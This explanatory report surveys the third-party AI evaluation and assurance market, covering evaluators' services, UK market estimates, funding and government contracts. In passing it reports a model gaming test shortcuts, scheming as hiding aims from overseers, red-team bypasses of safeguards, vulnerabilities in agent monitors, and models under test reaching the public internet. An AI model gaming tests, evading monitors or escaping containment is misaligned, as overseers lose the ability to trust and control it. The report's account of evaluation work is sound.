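# The commercial market for third-party AI evaluation and assurance

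## What do third-party AI evaluators and assurance firms sell, and to whom?

Third-party AI evaluators and assurance firms test AI systems, check the companies that build or use them, and report the results to people who cannot easily check for themselves. These organizations neither build nor use the systems they assess, and they do the work for someone else. The systems range from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to a bank's software for scoring loan applications. Companies that train AI models, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also test their own products extensively, and third-party work adds to that testing.

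### What the buyer gets

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI gave it two pre-release versions of the model for about a week, with the filter on biological content switched off. SecureBio tested the later version on its question sets, including 322 questions on practical virology, where the model scored 52% and beat every human specialist who had taken the test. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two versions. The resulting public report included scores and refusal rates. It concluded that the model usually declined to give practical help with dangerous work, but SecureBio had not systematically tried to break those refusals and was unsure how well they would hold.

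A raw score means little until experts have reviewed it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes that the model had obtained by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test supports, exactly which system the evaluators tested, how much computing power they allowed it, and how they looked for distortions of this kind.

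Developers also bring in outsiders for work that falls short of a full independent test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two such arrangements. In a methodology review, outside assessors read the developer's experiments and recommend changes. OpenAI chose a review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few organizations outside the large developers could have repeated the experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it would help a novice.

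Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Irregular, a security company, sells this service to developers. According to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), Irregular runs controlled simulations that test a model's potential for misuse in cyber operations and how well it resists attacks. The developer gives Irregular access to the model, and Irregular reports the vulnerabilities in time for the developer to build safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models. Its red team found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

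An audit checks a company's systems, records or conduct against stated criteria and ends in a judgement. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a service from the British Standards Institution (BSI). The customer gives BSI access to its algorithms, models and datasets. BSI assesses whether the system performs as intended, using an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently, and the customer receives independent verification of the result. Audits of frontier developers are rarer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that auditing in its full sense, which requires deep access to confidential information about the whole company, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples of the least demanding level of auditing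 it proposes.

A certification is a formal statement that a person, process or system meets a standard. In the UK government's example, a firm that tests model performance for clients could submit its testing procedure to a certification body, which would compare the procedure with a published standard and issue a certificate. Few firms have done this for AI, because most of the standards are new. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that price will also deter firms. In a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an established cybersecurity scheme, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek it because of the cost. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessing or certifying body is competent to do its work.

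All of these products fall under AI assurance, the UK government's term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Suppliers often combine several for one client. For example, an insurer that wants to automate part of its claims handling might give a supplier the model, a sample of past claims and its internal rules, pay for a bias audit and a performance test, and take the report to its board or regulator.

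### Two segments

Frontier evaluation, the testing of frontier models and their developers, has a few very large customers. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, which is most of the field in the United States. Governments account for much of the remaining demand. Evaluators typically look for dangerous abilities or conduct, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, working autonomously for long stretches, or scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Developers want the results to help them decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs, and they publish summaries to support their own claims about risk.

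General AI assurance serves many organizations of ordinary size that build or use ordinary AI systems. The UK government put the number of British suppliers at 524. Martin Cooper, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that the practice is most mature in financial services, life sciences and self-driving vehicles, where companies were already subject to safety rules and outside audits. Suppliers usually sell bias audits, performance tests and reviews of internal controls to buyers who want something to show a regulator, customer or business partner. Demand is still weak in places because many potential buyers don't understand the risks of AI well enough to see how assurance would help them.

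The segments overlap when an ordinary company builds its product on a frontier model. An auditor can examine what the company added, but much of the product's behavior comes from the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier system the company relies on.

### Why an outside opinion can be worth buying

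A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests went badly and how thoroughly its staff looked for problems. A hospital considering the model knows almost none of this, and neither does an insurer asked to cover the hospital. If two developers both claim to have tested carefully but only one has spent the money to do so, a customer who cannot tell them apart will pay both the same price, and the careful developer will earn less from each sale. Economists call the result adverse selection, in which the market drives out quality that buyers cannot observe. Brundage and colleagues see this danger in frontier AI and argue that a credible audit would let customers, investors and insurers identify the careful developer.

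A developer's own assurances are not enough, because the developer gains from a quick release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even an honest team can share its employer's blind spots. Publishing everything would not work well either, because some details would help attackers or competitors and most readers could not interpret the rest. An outside expert can read confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement and publish a conclusion. The public seems to have similar doubts about developers. In focus groups that Cooper describes, which had only 35 participants, people distrusted checks carried out only by profit-seeking developers and cared as much about who did the checking as about what the checks covered.

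There is reasonable evidence that outside evaluators find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), identified before release and that developers then fixed. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents found several new vulnerabilities. There is much less evidence for the commercial half of the argument, that customers and insurers will reward an audited developer. For this, Brundage and colleagues rely on examples from other industries, such as Underwriters Laboratories' product testing, and on a proposed insurance standard. Several of them work for organizations that conduct AI assessments or stand to sell audits.

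An independent assessment is also of little use if the test is bad. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most. A buyer who cannot judge the AI system may be no better at judging the assessor, and would then not know whether to trust the assessment.

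### The suppliers and their income

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work evaluating frontier AI, and they fund it in different ways. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. SecureBio is funded by a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, project work for developers, and fees from licensing its tests to them. Transluce, which builds automated tools for examining AI systems, asks for donations. Developers and governments have used its tools.

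Apollo Research, a specialist company that tests models for scheming, spent its early years under a charitable sponsor. In January 2026 it announced its change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited fast-growing demand for its evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. Apollo has raised money from investors and is building a product that monitors AI coding agents, while philanthropy still pays for part of its research. Irregular, another specialist, has always been a commercial company. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding and annual revenue in the millions.

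Consultancies and accountancy firms mostly work in general AI assurance, which they can sell to clients alongside their existing advice on risk and compliance. Cooper reports that only 84 of the 524 British suppliers in this segment specialize in AI assurance. Certification bodies such as BSI charge organizations that want a verification or certificate to show to others.

### Who pays

Four kinds of payer support this work, and a single supplier may draw on all but one of them.

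The most obvious buyer is the company being assessed. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credit for using its models, and some decline. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, does other engagements for free, and discloses which applies. Being paid by the developer is convenient because the developer already controls access to the model, but it gives the assessor a reason to keep the client happy.

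The assessed company's customer could pay instead. For example, a hospital or bank might commission its own check before buying an AI system. This suits general assurance, where the customer has a particular system and use in mind, but it suits frontier evaluation badly, because thousands of businesses rely on the same model and each would prefer that another one paid. METR, SecureBio and Apollo describe no substantial income from this source.

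Governments pay for expertise they lack in-house. By May 2024, Apollo Research had a contract to develop deception tests for the UK institute. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, after an earlier award from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

Philanthropy funds work that no customer has ordered. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly because it judged that government institutes could not fulfil even their basic mandates without outside help. Donors can have ties to developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, credits the AI Safety Fund in *Latest from the FMF* with supporting SecureBio's virology test.

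Investors provide large sums, but they are not a fifth type of payer because they fund firms in expectation of later sales. The two largest sums here, Irregular's $80 million from investors and METR's $71 million from donors, were not payments for assessments.

### Chronology

- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 after letting outside groups test early versions.
- **May 2023:** Apollo Research announces its founding.
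- **November 2023:** The British government starts evaluating frontier systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- **December 2023:** ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, takes the name METR as it becomes independent.
- **November 2024:** The UK government publishes its first analysis of the AI assurance market.
- **September 2025:** Irregular, which began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, announces its $80 million.
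- **October 2025:** METR publishes its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk.
- **January 2026:** Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launches the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to press for outside audits, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- **February 2026:** SecureBio announces its European contract.
- **June 2026:** METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which four developers opened their most capable internal models.
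- **July 2026:** Models under test at the UK institute and at Irregular reach real systems on the public internet, in incidents that OpenAI (2026) discloses the next month.
- **September 2026:** Leaders of METR and Apollo testify to the US Senate about the risks of AI agents.
- **November 2026:** Apollo Research describes a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators work for four months across training, testing and internal use of models.

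## How large is the AI assurance market by the UK government's estimates?

The UK government estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in Britain and that their assurance work adds about £1.01 billion a year to the economy. The figures come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the first official attempt to measure the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the report and hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to do the economic analysis. The estimate covers general AI assurance but leaves out almost all frontier evaluation. It also counts assurance work by AI developers and by companies that use AI, so third parties account for only part of the £1.01 billion, probably less than half.

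### What the £1.01 billion measures

The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use to produce it. An auditor that sells £1 million of bias audits and spends £300,000 of it on cloud computing and subcontractors adds £700,000, most of which goes to wages and profits. GVA is therefore smaller than revenue, and people confuse the two. For example, *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the £1.01 billion as revenue.

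Revenue can be much larger than GVA. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the whole British AI sector's 2023 revenue at £14.2 billion and its GVA at £5.8 billion. At that ratio, £1.01 billion of GVA from assurance would correspond to nearly £2.5 billion of revenue. The real figure is probably lower, because consultancies spend mostly on their own staff and buy relatively little from other firms.

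The estimate also describes an earlier market than its publication date suggests. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists a £159,725 award to Frontier Economics under the AI Assurance Programme for work from November 29, 2023 to March 22, 2024. This was very probably the market study, in which case Frontier had less than four months for it and gathered its data well before DSIT published the results.

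### How the estimate works

DSIT published the results in its main report and Frontier's full economic assessment in an annex. Readers can check parts of the calculation using only the headline figures.

Frontier Economics first needed a list of suppliers, which official statistics could not provide because they sort businesses by industry and have no category for AI assurance. Frontier had met this problem before, when it studied data assurance, the business of checking whether data can be trusted. According to an earlier UK government report on AI assurance, Frontier and its partner glass.ai found 890 data assurance firms with 30,000 staff. Frontier's *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* says a distinct market was hard to identify because firms in several traditional sectors had made data assurance part of a wider offer. AI assurance is hard to identify as a distinct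 market for the same reason.

Frontier's analysis sorts AI assurance suppliers into four types: specialized firms, AI developers, diversified firms and in-house adopters. DSIT defines the 84 specialized firms as companies for which assurance is part of the core offering. It does not define the other three types in its main report, but the names suggest that AI developers build AI, diversified firms are companies such as consultancies that sell assurance among many other services, and in-house adopters use AI and do their own assurance.

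| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialized assurance firms | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |
| Total | 524 | 100% |

The hardest step is deciding how much of each firm's business to count. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that QinetiQ, a defense company, tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. Some of that equipment contains AI, but most of it presumably does not. An economist has to estimate what share of the testing to count, because including all of it would greatly inflate the market and including none would leave out real work. The company's accounts may provide little basis for that estimate.

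DSIT estimates that the 524 firms have 12,572 employees in AI assurance, and that specialized firms and AI developers account for 96% of them. This leaves about 500 people for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of between two and three each. Large consultancies employ thousands, so Frontier must have counted only a small part of their staff.

The same check gives a less plausible result for the developers. Specialized firms and AI developers together have about 12,070 assurance workers in 309 firms, an average of 39. DSIT's sector study found 64,539 employees in 3,713 AI companies in 2023, an average of 17. It would be odd for assurance suppliers to average more than twice as many assurance workers as AI companies average AI workers. A few very large developers could explain the gap, as could a method that counted some ordinary engineers as assurance staff. Taken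 at face value, the two studies imply that nearly one in five people in the British AI sector worked on assurance, which seems too many.

The value per worker looks more plausible, at about £80,000 a year compared with about £90,000 across the AI sector in 2023. The main doubt is therefore about the headcount, and any error there probably carries over into the GVA estimate.

The people Frontier interviewed suggested that supply lagged behind possible demand, and Frontier used this as evidence that the market was below its potential. DSIT also paid another company, DG Cities, to survey 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interview 30 senior ones. That research covers what buyers know and want, and was not the source of the £1.01 billion figure.

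### Who the suppliers are

Mean GVA per firm is about £1.9 million. The specialized firms contribute £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each, while the other 440 firms average about £1.5 million each from their assurance work. DSIT describes the specialized firms as mostly small and medium-sized businesses, many with only a handful of staff, so a few larger companies probably account for much of the £0.36 billion.

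DSIT presents the rise in specialized firms, from 17 in its *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023) to 84, as evidence of rapid growth. A change in method more likely explains most of the increase. The earlier study set out to measure the whole AI sector, and a dedicated search for assurance firms would find more of them even if the market had not grown. A fivefold rise is also possible but would have been very fast, since the earlier study came out in March 2023, only about a year before Frontier finished its work. DSIT adds that 80% of the specialized firms showed signs of growth, but it does not define those signs in the main report.

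The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives the total as 524 companies in its foreword, but a page later it cites the same 2024 analysis for a count of 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The roadmap does not explain the difference. The other 363 may be foreign companies with British operations, or the smaller number may leave out developers and in-house teams. Quoting 524 as the number of British assurance companies could therefore overstate it threefold.

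The suppliers' locations are also uncertain. DSIT estimates that between 47% and 69% are in London and between 5% and 12% are in South East England, with similar shares in Scotland and the North West. Given ranges this wide, the employment figure of 12,572 is better read as "somewhere above ten thousand".

These firms sell two main kinds of product. One is advice, training and help with procedures. For example, a supplier might help a retailer decide who must approve a new AI system and what records to keep. The other is technical tools that test the AI system itself, such as software that compares a recruitment model's error rates for men and women. DSIT's main report does not split the £1.01 billion between these two very different products. DSIT suggested that accreditation services might become a third group, but found no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance in the UK at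 the time.

Services also vary by supplier. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, interviewed providers and found services ranging from light advice to full audits of a system from design to use. DSIT, citing the DRCF's work, reports that larger providers tended to offer full audits with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to audit a client's governance without examining the system closely.

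### How much of it is third-party work

The government's figure measures all AI assurance by businesses, including companies' assurance of their own systems. DSIT found that AI developers were the largest group of suppliers as well as important customers. It attributed this partly to developers' better access to their own models. The 2025 roadmap states that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

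A rough estimate of the third-party market is £0.4 billion, or about two-fifths of the headline figure. Specialized firms contribute £0.36 billion. Diversified firms and in-house adopters have 4% of the workforce, and add another £0.04 billion if their staff are about as productive as the average. The total would be higher if developers sell a lot of assurance to other companies, or if consultants at diversified firms bring in much more per head than the average. It would be lower if it excluded the training courses, advice and software that specialized firms sell to clients who then assess themselves.

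DSIT's estimate includes very little frontier AI evaluation. DSIT excluded nonprofits, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services. That rules out METR and SecureBio, and probably Apollo Research, which still had a charitable sponsor at the time. A commercial specialist the size of Irregular would change the £1.01 billion total by less than 1%. The total might include testing by frontier developers with British offices, such as Google DeepMind, but DSIT does not name the 225 developers it counted. If it did include the work of these companies' safety teams, it counted that work as in-house.

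The estimate therefore doesn't measure how well frontier evaluators are doing financially. If OpenAI and Anthropic doubled their spending on outside testing, or stopped it altogether, the British total would hardly change.

The government has studied security work separately. In November 2024 DSIT commissioned Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*. It covers companies that protect AI systems and other software from attack, and uses a method it describes as experimental. A company that red-teams AI systems could appear in both studies, so adding the two counts may count some firms twice. A narrow definition of the market centered on security would also give a much smaller figure than DSIT's broad one.

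### The comparison with the United States, Germany and France

DSIT claims that Britain's AI assurance market is larger relative to gross domestic product in 2023 than those of the United States, Germany and France. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so an American market of £7 billion would still count as smaller in this comparison. DSIT's main report gives no figures for the other three countries, so it does not show how large Britain's lead is.

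Differences in terminology could also bias the comparison toward Britain. DSIT points out that the American standards agency, NIST, uses "AI risk management" for much of what Britain calls AI assurance, and that the different vocabularies make the international market hard to navigate. If the economists identified firms partly by how they describe themselves, an American or German firm would be easier to miss than an identical British one. The comparison may still be right, since Britain has large financial and professional services industries, which both buy assurance and have experience selling it. But readers can't rely on it much without seeing the foreign estimates.

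### Four reasons the market may be too small

Frontier concluded that the British market was below its potential despite this apparent lead. DSIT estimates that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than suppliers' current turnover. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so the size of unmet demand is very uncertain. Because the estimate measures spending rather than GVA, it cannot be added to the £1.01 billion.

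Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* derives four barriers from economic theory and the market's characteristics: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. DSIT's research suggests how each could work in practice.

Suppliers often cannot see enough of a client's system to test it properly, and clients often cannot judge what they are buying. Low awareness of some services also limits demand. Almost all the business leaders in DSIT's survey knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red-teaming. The £1.01 billion estimate does not adjust for quality, and some of the assurance clients buy may be poor. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used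 measures that could cause harm.

A positive externality is a benefit to people who did not pay for it. When a hospital pays for a careful test of a diagnostic system, its patients benefit, and so do other hospitals if the developer fixes any faults found for everyone. But the hospital has little reason to count their gain when it sets its budget. This fits DSIT's finding that most customers bought assurance mainly to protect their reputations. Such customers will tend to pay for tests of faults that could embarrass them and neglect those that would mostly hurt others.

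Uncertainty about the AI market discourages suppliers from investing. A firm that spends a year building a test for recruitment software is betting that employers will use such software and that the rules will require, or at least reward, the test. DSIT found that companies were unsure how future British rules would apply and how they would interact with the European Union's AI Act. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules.

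Coordination failure happens when everyone would gain from a common approach but nobody wants to go first. Suppliers hesitate to adopt a standard that customers don't ask for, and customers don't ask because few suppliers meet it. Terminology is also a problem, with 31% of survey respondents complaining about the lack of international standard terms. DSIT's interviewees in finance preferred the term "risk management".

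Frontier proposed five areas for policy: raising awareness, creating incentives to use assurance, setting up accreditation schemes, supporting research, and forming consortiums. The government has taken up several of these, with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and plans for professional certification. In June 2026 it launched an AI assurance consortium with BCS (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). Incentives would probably increase demand most in the short run, because they do not depend on first teaching buyers what assurance is.

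Later evidence from one sector supports part of this diagnosis. Karner and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers in defense, national security and policing between August and October 2025. Like Frontier, they found information asymmetries and confusion about what was on offer. They also found slow procurement, a shortage of skills and a lack of long-term funding. They conducted only 15 interviews, and these problems may be less severe in sectors where secrecy doesn't make purchasing harder.

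### The forecasts for 2035

The government has published two forecasts for 2035, one almost three times the other.

| Forecast GVA in 2035 | Condition | Multiple of £1.01 billion | Implied annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | Growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years | 6.5 | 18.5% | 4.1 years |
| Over £18.8 billion | Barriers to widespread AI adoption come down | 18.6 | about 30% | 2.6 years |

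The growth rates follow from the market values. An increase from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035 multiplies the market by about 6.5 over 11 years, which is compound growth of about 18.5% a year. If the £1.01 billion describes 2023 instead, the growth takes 12 years and the rates drop to about 17% and 28%.

DSIT projects from past growth that the market will reach £6.53 billion even if many of the current barriers remain, and expects it to exceed that figure if the government and industry remove them. The projection does not guarantee this growth or attribute any of it to policy. techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, reported that the market could grow to over £6.5 billion if barriers were addressed, which suggests that the figure depends on removing them. The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*,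 described the market as "set to grow six-fold", which makes the growth sound certain.

The past growth rate looks slightly doubtful. At 18.5% a year, a market worth £1.01 billion would have been worth about £430 million five years earlier. That seems high for around 2019, when hardly anyone used the term "AI assurance" and most of the specialized firms had not yet been founded. The rate may reflect how fast the suppliers grew as companies, whatever they were selling. An AI developer that doubled its staff would then raise the growth rate for assurance even if it did no more testing than before.

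Small changes in the annual growth rate also make a large difference over 11 years, and nobody can forecast the growth of a market this young to within a few percentage points. At 10% a year the market would reach only £2.9 billion by 2035, and at 25% it would reach £11.8 billion.

The £18.8 billion forecast is less well supported. It appears in the ministerial foreword to the 2025 roadmap, which gives no model or calculation for it. Karner and colleagues repeat the number and cite only the roadmap. The forecast's condition concerns barriers to adopting AI in general, not to buying assurance, which suggests a model in which assurance spending rises with the use of AI. If so, the forecast depends mostly on how quickly British companies adopt AI. The roadmap's own measures, which concern the quality, skills and information of assurance providers, could affect adoption only indirectly, by making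 companies more confident about using AI.

The higher forecast of £18.8 billion for assurance in 2035 is considerably larger than the GVA of the whole UK AI sector in 2024, which DSIT's sector study put at £11.8 billion. The sector's GVA rose by 57% in 2023 and by 103% in 2024. If it grew by 30% a year until 2035, assurance could reach £18.8 billion without taking a larger share of the sector. That would be slower than the sector's recent growth, but few industries grow that fast for over a decade.

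Both forecasts also assume that more AI means more assurance, which is why DSIT calls assurance a derivative product. The assumption is reasonable, but it does not guarantee sales for third parties. Karner and colleagues found that British national security organizations, which were among the first to adopt AI, built their own assurance teams because the outside market was then very new. They still do most of the work themselves and use external tools only for specialized tasks. Defense organizations with fewer experts depend much more on outsiders. If large companies also do most of their assurance themselves as they gain experience with AI, total assurance could grow as forecast while independent firms' share of it shrinks.

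Forecasts for the global market are even rougher. Karner and colleagues cite modelling that puts the global market for AI assurance technologies at $276 billion by 2030. DSIT's 2024 report cites an estimate of $184 billion for the entire global AI industry in 2024. The two figures come from different sources and use different definitions, but taken together, they imply that the assurance market alone would be larger in 2030 than the whole AI industry was in 2024.

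The government's estimate is getting old. DSIT's publication page for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* lists no revision since November 6, 2024, and Karner and colleagues were still using the £1.01 billion figure in January 2026. The number of British AI companies rose from 3,713 to 5,862 in 2024, after Frontier had finished counting. Assurance has probably grown too, but there is no official figure for how much.

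## What have governments bought from evaluation organizations?

Governments have bought test questions, attack code, risk models and expert labor from evaluation organizations, mostly in small contracts. The UK AI Security Institute usually pays between £60,000 and £500,000 for a piece of work. A few awards are much larger. The institute agreed to pay one research nonprofit £5 million, the European Commission put out a tender worth €9.08 million, and the UK government gave its own measurement laboratory £10.5 million.

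### How public money reaches an evaluator

In procurement, the government decides what it wants to know and pays a supplier for defined deliverables. The buyer can direct the work closely. Under one of the UK institute's contracts, listed in Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, the institute gives detailed guidance on each deliverable. The supplier writes chemistry and biology questions and grading rubrics, finds experts to answer the questions so that the institute can compare their answers with the model's, and finds other experts to do the grading. The buyer usually controls the results too, although the British award notices leave ownership to the contracts.

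A grant lets the applicant decide more of what to study. The government names a theme, researchers propose projects, and the funder chooses among them. DSIT (2025) advertised grants of £50,000 to £200,000 from the UK institute's Challenge Fund, with applications due by August 1, 2025.

In 2026, Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, offered a total of £4.5 million through *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* for tests of AI models in health and materials science. It wanted projects that cost £500,000 to £750,000 and lasted six to twelve months. Winners had to publish an open benchmark, with software that anyone could use to run it, but they could sell licences to the larger dataset behind it. Companies also had to share the cost. A small company with £400,000 of eligible costs, for example, could claim at most £280,000. Innovate UK told applicants to expect about a 10% chance of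 success.

In a prize competition, the government sets a problem, each team works at its own expense, and only the winners get paid. Ownership of the entries depends on the prize's rules. Prizes suit narrow problems with a clear test of success, but they work less well for frontier evaluation because few teams can get access to an unreleased model.

A government innovation fund can pay for new methods through either grants or contracts, so an evaluator has to read the terms of each funding call to learn who will choose the problem and own the work.

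### The UK AI Security Institute as a buyer

The institute is part of DSIT, which signs its contracts. Until February 2025 it went by the name AI Safety Institute.

| Date | Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology tests for models that use software tools | £235,084 |
| January 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards | £293,151 |
| January 2024 | Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £160,750 |
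| July 2024 | Deloitte | Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | New attacks on models and defenses against them | almost £460,000 |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 |
| November 2024 | Faculty | Study of threats to models' safeguards | £298,630 |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5,000,000 |
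| October 2025 | SaferAI | Review of the institute's own methods | £63,543 |
| 2025 or later | RAND Europe | Methods for tracking AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 |

These ten awards total about £9.6 million, and the two largest account for three-quarters of that. The list is incomplete: it omits the chemistry contract, for which Find Tender's *LLM Benchmarking (Chem)* records an open competition, and some notices appear very late. DSIT (2025) published notice of the Smarter Society award almost a year after making it, and six months after the work was due to end. A missing notice is therefore weak evidence that the institute bought nothing.

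Smarter Society was hired to administer a fund through which the institute bought evaluations from others, to "massively increase" the number it could run. The £2.3 million probably includes the payments to those evaluators, since five months of administration would cost far less. DSIT does not name the evaluators in its public award notice.

In its early months the institute often bought without competition. DSIT (2024) justified the award to FutureHouse, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, by saying that for technical reasons nobody else could supply the tests. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* gives the same reason for choosing Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute. DSIT also awarded the first Pattern Labs contract directly. By April 2024 it had increased the Pattern Labs contract from £195,434 (DSIT, 2024) and the Turing Innovations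 contract from £107,167 (DSIT, 2024), each by exactly half. The identical increases suggest that DSIT was buying more weeks of the same people's time.

Later contracts attracted more bidders. Deloitte was one of four bidders for the contract in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) recorded 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses. This shows that many organizations wanted the work, but perhaps not that all of them could have done it well. Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a nonprofit research group, won. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks and price 20%. The contract's £5 million value was twice DSIT's initial estimate, and the notice does not explain the difference. For both contracts, DSIT used a purchasing system in which suppliers join an approved list and then compete for jobs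 that the government does not have to advertise.

Some of the contracts were for analysis. DSIT hired Faculty, a British AI company, to improve the institute's account of how attackers might get around safeguards (*AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024). Stotles lists a RAND Europe contract for methods to identify and monitor the risks of putting advanced AI into critical infrastructure. In the smallest contract, DSIT (2025) paid SaferAI, a nonprofit in Paris, to review how the institute itself assesses risk, a kind of outside check that governments rarely buy.

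The second Pattern Labs contract best shows how a supplier works from week to week. PublicTechnology reported that the company would spend the first month agreeing on requirements with the institute's researchers and planning how to find attacks. For the next five months it would deliver code, data and reports continuously and meet an institute researcher once a week. The code had to include new attacks, protections against them and experiments to measure both. Pattern Labs also had to build sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse, so the institute could measure how often an attack succeeded. The institute set the goal and gave the company considerable say over the method.

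### The European AI Office's tender

The European AI Office issued one large tender. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported that bids were due by August 25, 2025 and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU budget for digital technology.

The office divided the work into six lots. Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic institutions. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

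FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI (2026) announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the sociotechnical work with several partners, including the Dutch research organization TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. That project started in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

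Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis gives the value of its lot. If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years. Six organizations share the CBRN lot, so they would receive an average of about €84,000 a year each, roughly enough to employ one person. The real shares are surely uneven, but a contract of this size alone cannot support a specialist evaluator.

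### From specification to deliverable

The CBRN lot shows how a tender turns into tests. The AI Office has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models and to restrict them, and it wanted outside help in judging when a model is dangerous enough to act on. The specification, in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, asks the contractor to:

- hold workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
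- build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template
- carry out red-teaming and other complex tests on request
- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and methods

No single bidder was likely to have all of these skills, and the winning consortium divided them up. FAR.AI brings experience in red-teaming, SecureBio in biological threats, and SaferAI in risk modeling. Their three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modeling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

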